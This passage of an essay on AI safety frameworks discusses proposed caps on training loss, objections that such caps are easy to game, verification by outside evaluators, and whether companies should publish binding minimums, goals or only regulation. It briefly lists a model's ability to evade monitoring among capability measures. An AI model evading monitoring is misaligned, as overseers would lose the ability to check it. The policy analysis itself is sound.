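Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 that he was eager to work on shared measures but saw three problems with basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. It is easy to game, because a developer can change the number by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. And a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

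Kaplan's figures support the first objection well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and o1 scores 142.5. A limit on loss would have either allowed both models or stopped both, even though o1 is much more capable.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, capabilities at a fixed perplexity improved about half as fast as the best such models did overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, particularly because developers under a cap would put more effort into other methods. But even halving the speed would give safety researchers more time.

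Enforcing the limit would be harder than choosing a number. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't directly compare the results. The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's essay names no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing evaluators inside AI companies. Kaplan would also combine several measures, including a model's overall capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Combining them would make the limit harder to game but give companies more results to dispute.

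For now, the proposal is a recommendation to the industry, although Altman and Brockman call their central statement a "commitment". They write that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than surrender humanity's control over its future. This is a preference, and it doesn't specify what OpenAI must do or by when. They add that every leading developer "should be willing" to make the same commitment. To turn the commitment into a minimum, OpenAI would have to publish its first limit, name someone to check it, and say what it will stop doing when it reaches that limit. It could do this alone, with less antitrust risk than if it agreed on a limit with its competitors.

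### The case against two tiers

A company could avoid having to separate minimums from goals by publishing only minimums. Its framework might then fit on a page. Employees could remember it, journalists could check it, and nobody would mistake a goal for a promise. The company would also get no credit for goals it didn't intend to pursue. Where the law makes a company follow its whole framework, leaving out goals would also remove the risk of a court enforcing one.

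In July 2026, Britain's nuclear regulator proposed replacing its Basic Safety Objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels", which mark the point where inspectors should stop seeking improvements (ONR, 2026). ONR writes in the draft that these "should not be viewed as targets or objectives". The dose level for people outside a site would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. ONR planned to publish the final version by the end of the year. If it keeps the change, Britain will have a legal limit and a duty to reduce risk, but no official objective.

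Deleting the goals could work well in Britain, because operators would still have to make every reasonably practicable improvement. An AI company that deleted its goals would usually have no such duty. Its staff and managers would probably still have goals, but the public would learn of them from speeches and blog posts, and nobody would have to report on them. When the American Bar Association removed the aspirational tier from its ethics code in 1983, many of the ideals reappeared in the rules and comments. Even so, a company that isn't willing to report on its goals would do better to leave them out of its framework.

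A more fundamental objection is that companies shouldn't write these minimums at all. American water companies don't decide how much arsenic is acceptable in drinking water. If a government set binding rules for AI, AI companies couldn't choose their own limits either.

The companies accept much of this argument. By July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation of the most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Williams and Freund think Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since it justified weakening its own commitments by citing the problem of acting alone.

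Government rules take time. A new drinking water standard takes effect three years after EPA finalizes it, and water systems that need to build new equipment can get up to two more years. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in the five months after it rewrote its policy in February 2026. A law that fixed the February wording might have locked in a poor definition. It would also have stopped Anthropic from changing the threshold as its models approached it.

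A government could address some of this by setting a few minimums in law and letting a regulator update the technical details, as New York's law may allow. But goals would still be necessary. EPA can enforce its limit on arsenic, yet it still publishes a goal of zero because the law requires it to know how far the limit is from what would be safe.
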